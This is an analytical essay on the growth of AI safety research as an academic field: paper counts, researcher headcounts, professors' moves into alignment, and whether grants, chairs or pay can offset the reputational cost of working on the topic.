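The broadest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew by 312% over the period. These articles made up only about 2% of all AI research, the same share that ETO's *AI safety* (2024) gives for 2017 to 2022.

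The number of AI safety papers can quadruple while their share of AI research barely changes, if AI research as a whole grows about as fast. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 AI papers, or 2%, are about safety. If safety grows to 4,120 papers while the total quadruples to 200,000, its share is 2.06%. If the total only doubles, to 100,000, its share is 4.1%.

The total number of AI papers probably came closer to doubling. According to ETO, none of the ten countries that publish most on AI increased its output by more than 212% between 2019 and 2024, and American output rose by only 35%. The 2% figure is also an average over six years, so safety's share could have risen during that period. With steady growth, a fourfold increase in safety papers and a doubling of all AI papers would take safety's share from about 1.3% to 2.6%, and the six-year average would still be 2%.

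Much of this research has nothing to do with extinction. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This definition includes alignment, explainability, biased training data and robustness to noisy inputs, so it would cover a paper on a credit-scoring system that treats one group unfairly. It normally leaves out research agendas, so it probably wouldn't cover Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda on human extinction.

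A narrower count gives a very different result. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Papers on fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability went into other categories, so the count includes only work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
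|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2026 the number of safety papers rose about 21-fold while the total number of accepted papers rose 2.4-fold, so safety's share rose nearly ninefold. The sharpest jump came between 2023 and 2024. Most of the 2024 papers were written after both ChatGPT's release and the public statements of 2023, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

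Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers fall into four groups: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, robustness to hostile inputs, and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). A researcher can do all of this without mentioning extinction, and much of it became easier once there were capable language models to experiment on. Fewer than one in fifty of the safety papers are about scheming and deception (34 papers) or control (nine papers), which means ways to stay safe even if a model is trying to cause harm.

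If stigma had been the main thing keeping researchers from working on extinction risk, its decline should have led to more work on the topics closest to extinction, such as control and scheming. But these topics are new, and researchers often publish on them in reports and online posts, which the conference count excludes.

The number of articles on language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Safety research would have grown somewhat as a result, even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

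### Who is doing the work

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a traceable link to an organisation or funder that specialises in AI safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text did. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, too few to explain the drop in the share of linked papers. Most of the growth came from outside the small community that had worried about the problem for years, which is good evidence that AI safety has become a normal subject in machine learning.

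The number of specialists grew much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose about 15-fold over the same years. Unless the specialists became about seven times as productive, other people must have written many of the papers.

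These headcounts are rough. Their author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed each one's number of staff from its website. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the centre had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the ten listed, and that many academics do safety work without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. University groups make up about a fifth of the technical staff listed, but his objection suggests that the true proportion is higher.

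Professors who want to publish on superintelligence also now have an academic venue that did not exist in 2014. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies, ran a special track on alignment at its 2025 conference, and the papers fill 586 pages (AAAI, 2025). The call for the 2026 track invited work on controlling systems that surpass human intelligence. It aimed to put alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research" (AAAI, 2025).

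Specialist meetings have been well attended too. The *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) drew 160 people and the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) over 300, though company staff and officials also attend such events. The organisers planned the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* (2026) for September 2026, to help academics from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere find promising safety questions to work on.

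Students have moved into the field faster than anyone else. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, rose roughly 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. She had earlier compared academics' suspicion of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Organisations that hire for the field report plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. That shortage should have been milder if established professors had moved in at the same rate as students.

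### The professors

Two public lists give some idea of how many academics are involved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* listed 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 64 by November 2026. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has 59 entries. Nineteen people appear on both this list and the 2026 faculty list.

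Of the 59 supervisors, 19 (32%) are also on the institute's list of 64 names. If the supervisors were a random sample of all academics in the field, the list would include about 32% of the field, which would put the total at about 200 (64 × 59 / 19). Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

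This estimate is only good enough to suggest hundreds rather than thousands. Well-known people are likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The lists also have different purposes, which could make it too high. The institute's list includes philosophers and an astronomer, while the 80,000 Hours list includes statisticians and language researchers who may supervise a safety project only occasionally.

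Neither list shows when anyone started. Of the 64 faculty members, 28 are listed as assistant professors, although some titles are out of date. Of the 30 who joined after April 2024, 14 are listed as assistant professors and only five as professors or research professors. Those five include Elad Hazan of Princeton and Philip Torr of Oxford, who were both well known long before 2023. Another of the 30, Fazl Barez of Oxford, was already on the 2024 page as a researcher and has since moved up to the faculty list.

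Assistant professors aren't scarce on a membership page with "existential" in its title, which suggests that worry about tenure isn't the main obstacle, although nobody has worked out what proportion of all AI faculty they make up. Members can apply for money to support students, and they don't have to drop their other work to join.

The table gives some of the clearest cases of people who already had established academic careers before they took up AI safety.

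| Researcher | Known for | Date | Form of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | General AI | 2016 | Founded a centre at Berkeley |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum computing theory | 2022 | Took leave to work at OpenAI |
| Vincent Conitzer | Game theory in AI | 2022 | Set up a group on alignment among several AI systems |
| Max Tegmark | Cosmology | By 2022 | Ran an interpretability group at MIT |
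| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | 2025 | Founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics | After July 2025 | Took on a project about incentives for AI systems |

The dates for Conitzer, Tegmark and LawZero are approximate. They come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which dates David Krueger's group to 2016, when he was still a student.

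Russell, Aaronson, Conitzer and Tegmark all moved into the field before the public statements of 2023, so those statements can't have persuaded them to move. All four were senior enough to withstand some disapproval, as the reputational account predicts. But seniority also gives professors the time, money and students to try something new, which would have helped these four even if everyone had admired the topic.

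Most of them also kept using the methods they already knew. Bergemann and Morris study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and they are applying the same mathematics to AI, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose programme gave them a grant. Keeping a link to their earlier work had helped the scientists who moved into deep learning, and it probably helps in alignment too. This suggests that the supply of problems suited to a professor's existing skills matters a good deal.

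Some senior academics moved into safety by leaving their universities. Anca Dragan went from Berkeley to Google. Samuel Bowman's alignment group at New York University, which began in 2022 according to the headcount, had closed by 2024, and he now works at Anthropic. Both would appear as losses to the field in a count of professors, though neither stopped working on safety.

Others entered the field as students and became professors later. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) as a doctoral student and now has a group at Berkeley. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has led one at MIT since 2021. Krueger got a post at Cambridge and then one at Montreal. So open concern about the problem did not rule out a good academic job, at least for people who also published well in machine learning. There is no list of students who tried the same thing and failed, so the success rate is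 unknown.

### Old work under new names

Some of the growth may come from researchers who continued their usual work but began calling it safety research. Suppose that 400 (8%) of the 4,998 papers accepted by the three conferences in 2022 could have passed as safety research, but that only 48 were described that way. If the same share of papers had qualified in 2026 and all of them had been described as safety research, the count would have reached about 960, close to the actual 999, even if no one had changed topic.

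The real effect must be smaller, because the topics of safety papers also changed. Robustness to hostile inputs, an established subject, was the most common topic in 2020–2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on dangerous capabilities and deception grew from almost none.

Still, these labels are used loosely. The 2026 alignment track includes a test of how well language models write Chinese essays, a study of how models perceive colour and a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look (AAAI, 2026). In papers like these, "alignment" can mean little more than agreement with human judgement. The track also includes papers on models that lie and on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Authors may also have hoped that a special track would be easier to get into than the main one, which received nearly 29,000 submissions, according to AAAI.

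The word "safety" also has an older engineering meaning, and some researchers used it without runaway AI in mind. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists researchers who check the behaviour of control systems, assess the risks of autonomous vehicles and other machines, and teach robots to work safely around people. If the word had been bad for reputations in computer science when the centre was founded in 2018, a group doing this kind of work would have had good reason to choose another.

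Researchers sometimes change what they work on to follow demand. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some language researchers had embraced the fashionable kind of interpretability because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Transformer also reports complaints that newcomers to this work rediscover methods that language researchers already had. Someone who had studied the inside of language models for years could therefore become a "safety researcher" mainly because the people around her had started using the term.

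Some authors may also leave extinction out of a paper to make it easier to publish. None of the more than 90 papers listed in the contents of the 2026 alignment track mentions extinction or existential risk in its title. But Conitzer, Aran Nayebi and Bradley Knox, who are among the authors, all belong publicly to the Future of Life Institute's existential safety community, so they evidently aren't hiding their interest from colleagues. One paper that Conitzer co-wrote, on how people's moral opinions change over time, has no need to discuss extinction.

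Burden and colleagues describe a shift in vocabulary from "superintelligence" to "transformative AI", which refers to a system's effects on the world instead of its intelligence. They attribute this to the older term being vague and to some dangers not depending on superintelligence. Those are good reasons, but the newer term also sounds less like science fiction, and a cautious author might have chosen it for that reason.

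Work on extinction also stays out of academic venues for reasons other than fear of reviewers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in those venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and that they were too busy. None of these reasons is about stigma, but they meant that a professor who read only conference papers would have seen less of the field's work.

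### What the pattern fits

A fall in stigma would explain why so many of the new papers come from outside the old safety community and why the main AI societies now welcome the subject. Improvements in AI models are a more convincing explanation for the choice of topics. More jobs and grants would also have drawn people in. All of these changes happened within about three years.

Senior academics' slower response looks much like ordinary inertia. A professor with eight students and two active grants can't change topic as quickly as a student choosing a first project, and she may be happy with her current work. Many professors probably kept their existing topics and added AI safety through one or two students who wanted to work on it, much as the newly tenured academics whom Tripodi and colleagues followed added new topics to their old ones.

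Some senior academics may also have needed only an introduction. Arkose, an organisation that tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in safety, held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. When it was trying to stay open, Arkose said that its target group included professors. Afterwards, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement. The calls averaged 37 minutes and could hardly have changed the reputational cost of working on safety, so for these people the obstacle was more likely a lack of information or contacts. But people who agree to such a call are already curious, and "accelerated" could refer to a step as small as reading another paper.

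### How to count the movers

Publication records could show how many established professors changed direction. The conferences publish authors' names, and a language model has already sorted their papers by topic. A researcher could take every professor who published regularly at the three conferences before 2023 and had begun at least ten years earlier. The head of a laboratory is usually listed as last author, so she could compare the share of each professor's last-author papers that were about safety in 2018–2022 with the share in 2024–2026.

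Senior academics could reasonably be counted as having moved into the field if safety papers rose from under 10% of their output to over a third. A professor who went from one safety paper in 40 to 12 in 30 would qualify, because her share rose from 2.5% to 40%. A rise from none in 40 to three in 30 would be too small, and probably reflects a student's interest in the subject. To check whether academics had just relabelled their usual work as safety research, readers could judge a sample of the papers from their methods alone, with words such as "safety" and "alignment" blacked out.

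The count would mean little without a comparison topic. One option is image generation with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. Research on it also grew quickly in the early 2020s, and nobody risked ridicule by working on it. Suppose that 12% of young researchers moved into each topic, but 8% of established professors moved into diffusion models and only 3% into safety. General inertia among professors couldn't explain the five-point gap, because it would have slowed their move into diffusion models too. Disbelief in the danger would also be a poor explanation, since senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of it in the AI Impacts surveys. Stigma would be a serious possibility, as would a difference in how well the two topics suited professors' skills. If professors had moved into both topics at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that reputation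 was still keeping many of them out of safety.

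## Whether money can make up for reputational risk

A funder who wants more professors to work on alignment can try to pay them for the harm to their reputations. For the inequality V + M > q(n) × L to hold, the payment M must exceed q(n) × L − V, the expected reputational loss minus what the work is worth to the professor without the money.

### Two professors

The figures in this example are invented. Two machine learning professors, one untenured and one tenured, are each considering five years of work on extinction risk. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that her colleagues will hold it against her. If they do, the untenured professor's chance of getting tenure will fall by 20 percentage points, say from 70% to 50%, and she values tenure at $2 million more than what she would do without it. Each finds the topic more interesting than her next best project and would give up $100,000 to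 work on it.

| | Untenured | Tenured |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the lower chance of tenure, if colleagues object | $400,000 | $0 |
| Loss of grants, students and esteem, if colleagues object | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Total loss, if colleagues object | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected loss, at a 50% chance | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Interest of the topic | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Break-even payment | $150,000 | $50,000 |

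The tenured professor has more grants and students to lose, but she still needs a smaller payment because her job is safe.

The payment each professor would need depends heavily on how interesting she finds the topic. Suppose both would rather stay in computer vision, and moving would be as bad for each as losing $200,000, including the time spent learning a new literature. They would then need $450,000 and $350,000, and each would still want $200,000 even if all her colleagues approved. If instead both like the topic and the chance of hostility falls to 10%, their expected losses drop to $50,000 and $30,000, and they would take it up without extra pay.

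The untenured professor's $150,000 is probably too low. The payment would be certain, but her main loss is a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing a post worth $2 million. The calculation treats that as a loss of $200,000, which makes sense for an insurance company that can spread the risk over many people. A person with one career and a mortgage would want more, and some people wouldn't take the risk for any amount.

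### A salary supplement, a grant and a chair

The form of the payment also matters. A supplement of $30,000 a year for five years would give the untenured professor her $150,000, but it wouldn't impress her tenure committee, so she would be just as likely to lose her post.

She can spend little of a research grant on herself, but it pays for students and computers, and tenure committees usually count grants in a candidate's favour. If a grant halved the fall in her chance of tenure, from 20 percentage points to 10, her expected loss would drop by $100,000. The break-even payment would then be $50,000, even before counting the value of more students. A grant is less useful to a tenured professor who has plenty of funding and mainly fears losing the respect of old friends.

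An endowed chair is a post that a university pays for from the income on a gift. At a payout of 4% a year, a gift of $4 million would provide $160,000 a year indefinitely. A chair that came with tenure would remove the risk to an untenured professor's job, and unlike a grant it wouldn't need renewing. It would also tie the university's name to the topic. However, universities usually give chairs to eminent academics, who already have tenure, and even a chair can't attract good doctoral students who think the topic is silly.

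### The price of a bad name

The closest thing to a market price for stigma is the extra pay that executives get in stigmatized industries. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, found that US alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies paid their executives about $279,000 more than other companies did, after allowing for differences in skill, risk and corporate governance. That was 24% of the average pay in the sample, $1.18 million.

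Several checks suggest that the premium compensated for stigma. It was largest in tobacco, probably the most disliked of the three industries, and tobacco companies paid more if they were based in states that spent more on preventing smoking. The premium at arms manufacturers rose after a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies that improved their image through charity paid a smaller premium.

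The executives' careers also seem to have suffered in ways that higher pay could compensate for. Chief executives in the three industries sat on 14% fewer outside boards than other chief executives, and those in tobacco sat on 35% fewer. Executives who left companies in these industries had 68% lower odds of finding a new job within five years than other executives. If half of the others found one, about 24% of those from the stigmatised industries did.

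Other researchers disagree about how general this is. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) also found higher pay in the three industries, and found that it rose faster when the company did well. But *Are There Any Negative Career Consequences for Executives* reports no significant difference in pay outside the United States, and no lasting harm to directors' careers. The premium may depend on a country's attitudes or on how its companies set pay.

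Even a reliable premium would show only how much it takes to fill these jobs with willing people. An executive who doesn't mind other people's disapproval of cigarettes will accept less pay than one who does, and is more likely to take the job. Likewise, a funder who wants 50 more professors in alignment has to persuade only the 50 most willing, so the pay a typical professor would want may not matter much. The reputational risks also differ, because these executives face moral disapproval, while a professor who writes about extinction has more reason to fear ridicule.

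### The price of scientific freedom

Scientists will also give up money for things they value in their work. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers. He compared the offers each person received to separate the effect of scientific freedom on pay from the effect of ability. Otherwise, the best candidates might have got both the highest pay and the most freedom, hiding any trade-off. In a working paper, he estimated that firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less pay on average.

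This study measures scientists' preference for doing science, not stigma. Some of the pay they give up may also be an investment, since a biologist who publishes can more easily return to a university later. Still, the study suggests that money is a weak substitute for recognition, because a scientist who gives up a quarter of her pay to publish would presumably want at least that much extra to work on something her peers refuse to read.

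### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites scientists to apply. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, and found that even a small change of direction required substantial funding.

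A scientist's earlier work affected whether they applied much more than the money on offer did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's results, scientists whose past research was in the top 1% for similarity to the new topic were far more likely to apply. The effect of being in that group was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

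Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an early draft that estimated how much funding it takes to change a scientist's research direction. A change of one standard deviation, which the draft called "a qualitatively small difference", required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published summary omits these figures, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

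The NIH's topics were respectable medical research, so Myers measured the cost of switching topics rather than the cost of reputational risk. A move from computer vision to alignment could be larger than the ones he studied, although a computer scientist doesn't have to replace laboratory animals. He also found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra expense.

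In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 US professors to imagine receiving an unexpected grant for any research they liked. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and lasted from two to ten years. Each professor chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow. The most popular choice was making ongoing projects bigger, at 61%, and 33% chose doing projects less related to their current work.

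Larger grants made the professors more likely to expand their existing research. Raising the grant from $100,000 to $2 million increased the share who chose this by about eight percentage points and lowered the share who chose less related projects by about five, although the decrease could be due to chance. A large unrestricted grant to a computer vision professor will therefore probably fund more computer vision research.

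Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. This fits the break-even calculation, because eight years of funding does little to reassure a professor whose colleagues will vote on her job in three years. All these effects were small, however. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% shifted the professors' choices by only one or two percentage points, and Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies for it more than what they do with it. Only about 3% of the people they emailed completed the survey, but those who did had similar publication and funding records to those who didn't.

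The professors in the survey earned an average of about $157,000. If a professor wanted the same percentage premium for stigma as the executives got, she would need an extra $38,000 a year. That is far less than the $1 million a year in the NIH draft, but the two sums aren't directly comparable, since the first would be personal income and the second research funding. Still, if both are even roughly right, paying for stigma would be the cheaper part of recruiting a professor to alignment.

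### What private money bought

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, which paid for the first large grant programme in AI safety. That July, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of nearly 300 applicants. The awards came near the end of the period in which David Krueger remembers the most mockery.

The winners included established outsiders. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective, received money to study how systems can detect and explain anomalies. Vincent Conitzer won a grant to work on building ethics into AI, about seven years before he set up his alignment group. Both could do this research without saying anything about extinction. The programme therefore shows that respected computer scientists would accept money for safety research in 2015, but not that they would have accepted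 it for research openly about human extinction.

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported whole groups as well as single projects. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Two years earlier Russell had told GiveWell that the field lacked a technical framework, and a centre could pay people to spend years developing one. The centre also gave doctoral students a famous supervisor and a Berkeley affiliation. But Russell was already convinced of the risk, so the grant helped him act on his views and is little evidence of what it would take to win over someone who wasn't.

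In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, launched a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy provided some of the money. An assistant professor who won one of these grants could tell her tenure committee that she had National Science Foundation funding, and the programme's name wouldn't have alarmed the committee's members.

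### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the word "alignment" in the name of its grant programme, the Alignment Project. The programme opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. Recipients could also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

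More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and gave grants to about one applicant in 13, so lack of money was still keeping some willing people out of the field in 2025. The applications also suggest that the word "alignment" no longer deterred everyone with a reputation to protect, although the institute hasn't said how many applicants were professors or how many were new to the subject.

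Some established outsiders did come, including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and the theoretical physicist Eva Silverstein, who is best known for her work on string theory. She and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust an AI system during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong systems, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein had already helped develop a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether it can steer training towards safer results.

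Silverstein, like the two economists, could use methods she already knew. The funder accepted proposals from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, which in Myers's terms made the move shorter. This may have mattered as much as the size of the grants.

Applicants didn't have to defend talk of extinction either. When the UK government launched the project, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. A professor who thought the danger of extinction was nonsense could apply to work on making AI more trustworthy.

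### Scott Aaronson's leave

In 2022 two readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked him what would get him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson recalls answering that it "wasn't mostly about money". He wanted a technical question that suited his skills and that he might be able to answer. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked whether he was serious. Within months, Aaronson had arranged a year's leave to work for the company.

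Money may have played some part in Aaronson's decision to work for OpenAI. A reader of the forum LessWrong said that he had provisionally named a price of $500,000 for a year, but this is second-hand and doesn't show what OpenAI paid him. The terms also protected his academic career. He worked mostly from home in Texas, spent 30% of his time running his quantum research centre, and planned to return to his post.

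When people online suggested he had waited for the subject to become respectable, Aaronson wrote that he would "plead guilty". He had kept his distance from it until he could justify it to potential critics by pointing to GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text and image generators. This is among the clearest admissions by a senior academic that concern about critics delayed his move into the field.

But he gave other reasons too. In 2008 he had written a post called "The Singularity Is Far", and even supposing the danger was real, he couldn't see anything useful to do about it. By 2022 researchers could test ideas on working systems, and his former student Paul Christiano had begun to connect alignment with Aaronson's own field, the theory of how hard problems are to compute. In the inequality, V had risen and q(n) had fallen at about the same time.

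Aaronson also defended his caution by saying that he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He therefore thought the best time to join a fringe subject might be when it was about to become mainstream. This strategy works only if other people join earlier, and Aaronson admitted that his reasoning could be self-serving.

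Aaronson's leave lasted two years. In May 2024, in *Openness on OpenAI*, he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject "a huge mistake". He planned to move some of his academic work towards AI safety, recruit students to it and apply for grants, without giving up quantum computing. As a temporary contractor he had no shares in OpenAI, so he had no obvious financial reason to stay interested.

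In 2022 he also said he couldn't rule out that OpenAI had hired him so that it could say he was working on the problem, though its researchers had impressed him. If it had, OpenAI would have been paying for the use of his reputation, and some colleagues might have thought less of him for selling it.

### Whether anyone could hire Terence Tao

For years, people worried about AI have discussed paying Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, to work on alignment. In 2022 a LessWrong user called P. drafted an email to Tao and asked other readers for reasons not to send it. The draft quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said that his institute would gladly pay Tao. But Yudkowsky's advisers had all told him that people at Tao's level wouldn't work on problems that didn't interest them, and he said his institute had "extensively verified" that paying university professors didn't work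 particularly well either.

Yudkowsky didn't say in his comment whom the institute had approached or what it had offered. Even if many professors turned the institute down, they may have been rejecting the employer as well as the problem, since a small institute outside the universities couldn't offer much standing, and they might have accepted the same sum from Princeton.

Another reader gave counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, notes that Huawei's recruits kept working on subjects close to their earlier research, so their moves are evidence that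 money can persuade mathematicians to change employers. Kumar's move suggests that it can sometimes persuade them to change subjects too.

Colbourn wanted to offer people like Tao about $5 million for a year's work. He accepted that most of them weren't interested in buying things for themselves, but thought they might like to fund scholarships or found institutes. He also suggested paying their employers, for example by giving UCLA $5 million and Tao $10 million. A gift to the university would address the loss of colleagues' goodwill in a way that a salary can't, because a department that benefits from a professor's new topic has less reason to resent it.

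Colbourn also thought that an offer from "a lone crypto millionaire" might look like a crackpot's and damage the whole field's reputation, so he wanted a famous university or a respected academic to make it. But respected people would be reluctant to lend their names to the field until it had more prestige. He approached people and organisations privately, and none would take the idea on.

Colbourn quotes Yudkowsky's further objection that prize-winning mathematicians work in a field where it is quickly clear whether a result is right, and might do much worse in one where it isn't. Yudkowsky added that the funders couldn't tell good alignment work from bad either. If so, a group of geniuses could all accept $5 million each to work on alignment and still achieve nothing.

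Several LessWrong readers thought that P.'s draft was too pushy. One pointed out that Tao's blog already attracted cranks who told him he was wasting his time, and suggested that a professor who took the danger seriously should approach him instead. P. then heard that someone with a better chance was about to contact Tao, and left it to them. There is no public account of what came of it. Tao has since taken a great interest in AI, but mainly as a tool for doing mathematics. That fits what Yudkowsky's advisers said about people at Tao's level, although it doesn't show how he would have responded to a serious offer.

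### When the donor is the problem

Taking a grant can itself damage a professor's reputation if her colleagues distrust the donor. In the invented example, the untenured professor would lose $500,000 if her colleagues objected, and with a 50% chance of that she needed $150,000 to break even. Suppose a donor offers her $160,000, but the donor's name raises the chance to 70%. Her expected loss rises by $100,000, so she now needs $250,000 and the offer is $90,000 too small. If a funder whose name lowered the chance to 30% offered the same $160,000, she would need only $50,000 and would come out $110,000 ahead.

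Many of the field's early donors had ties to effective altruism, which some critics already compared to a religion. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Colbourn was about to publish his plan when FTX collapsed, but he shelved it because it seemed wrong to talk about spending so much money just then.

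Aaronson had agreed to speak about AI safety to his university's effective altruism club that same month. He still gave the talk, which he described as coming immediately after the worst disaster in the movement's history (Aaronson, 2022, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*).

Nobody seems to have measured how many academics turned down money, or regretted taking it, because of the FTX scandal. The Center for AI Safety had received money from FTX, yet hundreds of scientists signed its extinction statement just over six months after the company collapsed, so the scandal didn't make everyone avoid the organisation. But signing a statement is a much looser connection than putting a donor's name on a laboratory, and some signatories might still have refused a grant.

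Money from AI companies raises a different suspicion. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business are also partners. A professor with such a grant is studying how to make these companies' products safe, partly with the companies' money. Colleagues who think talk of AI risk is advertising could take this as proof, although companies that create a danger might also reasonably help pay to reduce it. OpenAI pools its money with the government's, so its name isn't on each grant, but critics can then say that the company is benefiting from the government's reputation.

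Scientists have already had this argument about the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on large questions, many of them about science and religion. Critics such as the biologists Jerry Coyne and Richard Dawkins thought scientists who accepted its money helped make religion look scientific. One of Price's opponents used the foundation against him in the same way, putting "courtesy of Templeton" in the title of a blog post that attacked his defence of cold fusion.

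Many good scientists took Templeton money anyway. In the 2000s it helped the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre start an institute that funded research on the foundations of physics. Both later helped found the Future of Life Institute, and both kept their university posts. This suggests that an unpopular donor needn't ruin the reputation of a physicist who has a good record and works in a respectable field. A young researcher on a suspect topic has less protection, because colleagues who dislike the donor may already dislike the topic.

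### Standing as well as cash

A grant from a respected public body might avoid these problems by offering standing as well as money, because the winner can say in her tenure file that well-known experts judged her proposal. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the Alignment Project's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, which a sceptical dean will recognise even if she knows nothing about alignment.

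The institute's own recruitment provides some evidence that people will accept lower pay in exchange for standing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has brought top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies. The institute says it has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But these recruits also got early access to the most advanced AI systems and a chance to influence policy, which may have mattered more to them than the government's good name. Someone leaving a company for government also isn't taking the same risk as an assistant professor who works on existential risk.

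The numbers of applicants don't show that a public funder attracts more people for the same money than a private one. Musk's money drew nearly 300 applicants in 2015 for about $7 million in grants, or roughly $23,000 per applicant. The Alignment Project opened with about $20 million and drew just over 800, or about $25,000 each. If the government's name had made a large difference, we might expect more applicants per dollar, especially since far more people worked in AI by 2025. However, the later programme asked specifically for work on alignment, and people who wanted to work on it had many more jobs and grants to choose from by then.

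A public body's support also has to last long enough to be useful. In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It later wrote on the programme's page that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An assistant professor who had used a two-year grant from the first round to start an alignment group might need new funding well before her tenure decision, and might have to ask the donors she had hoped not to be associated with.
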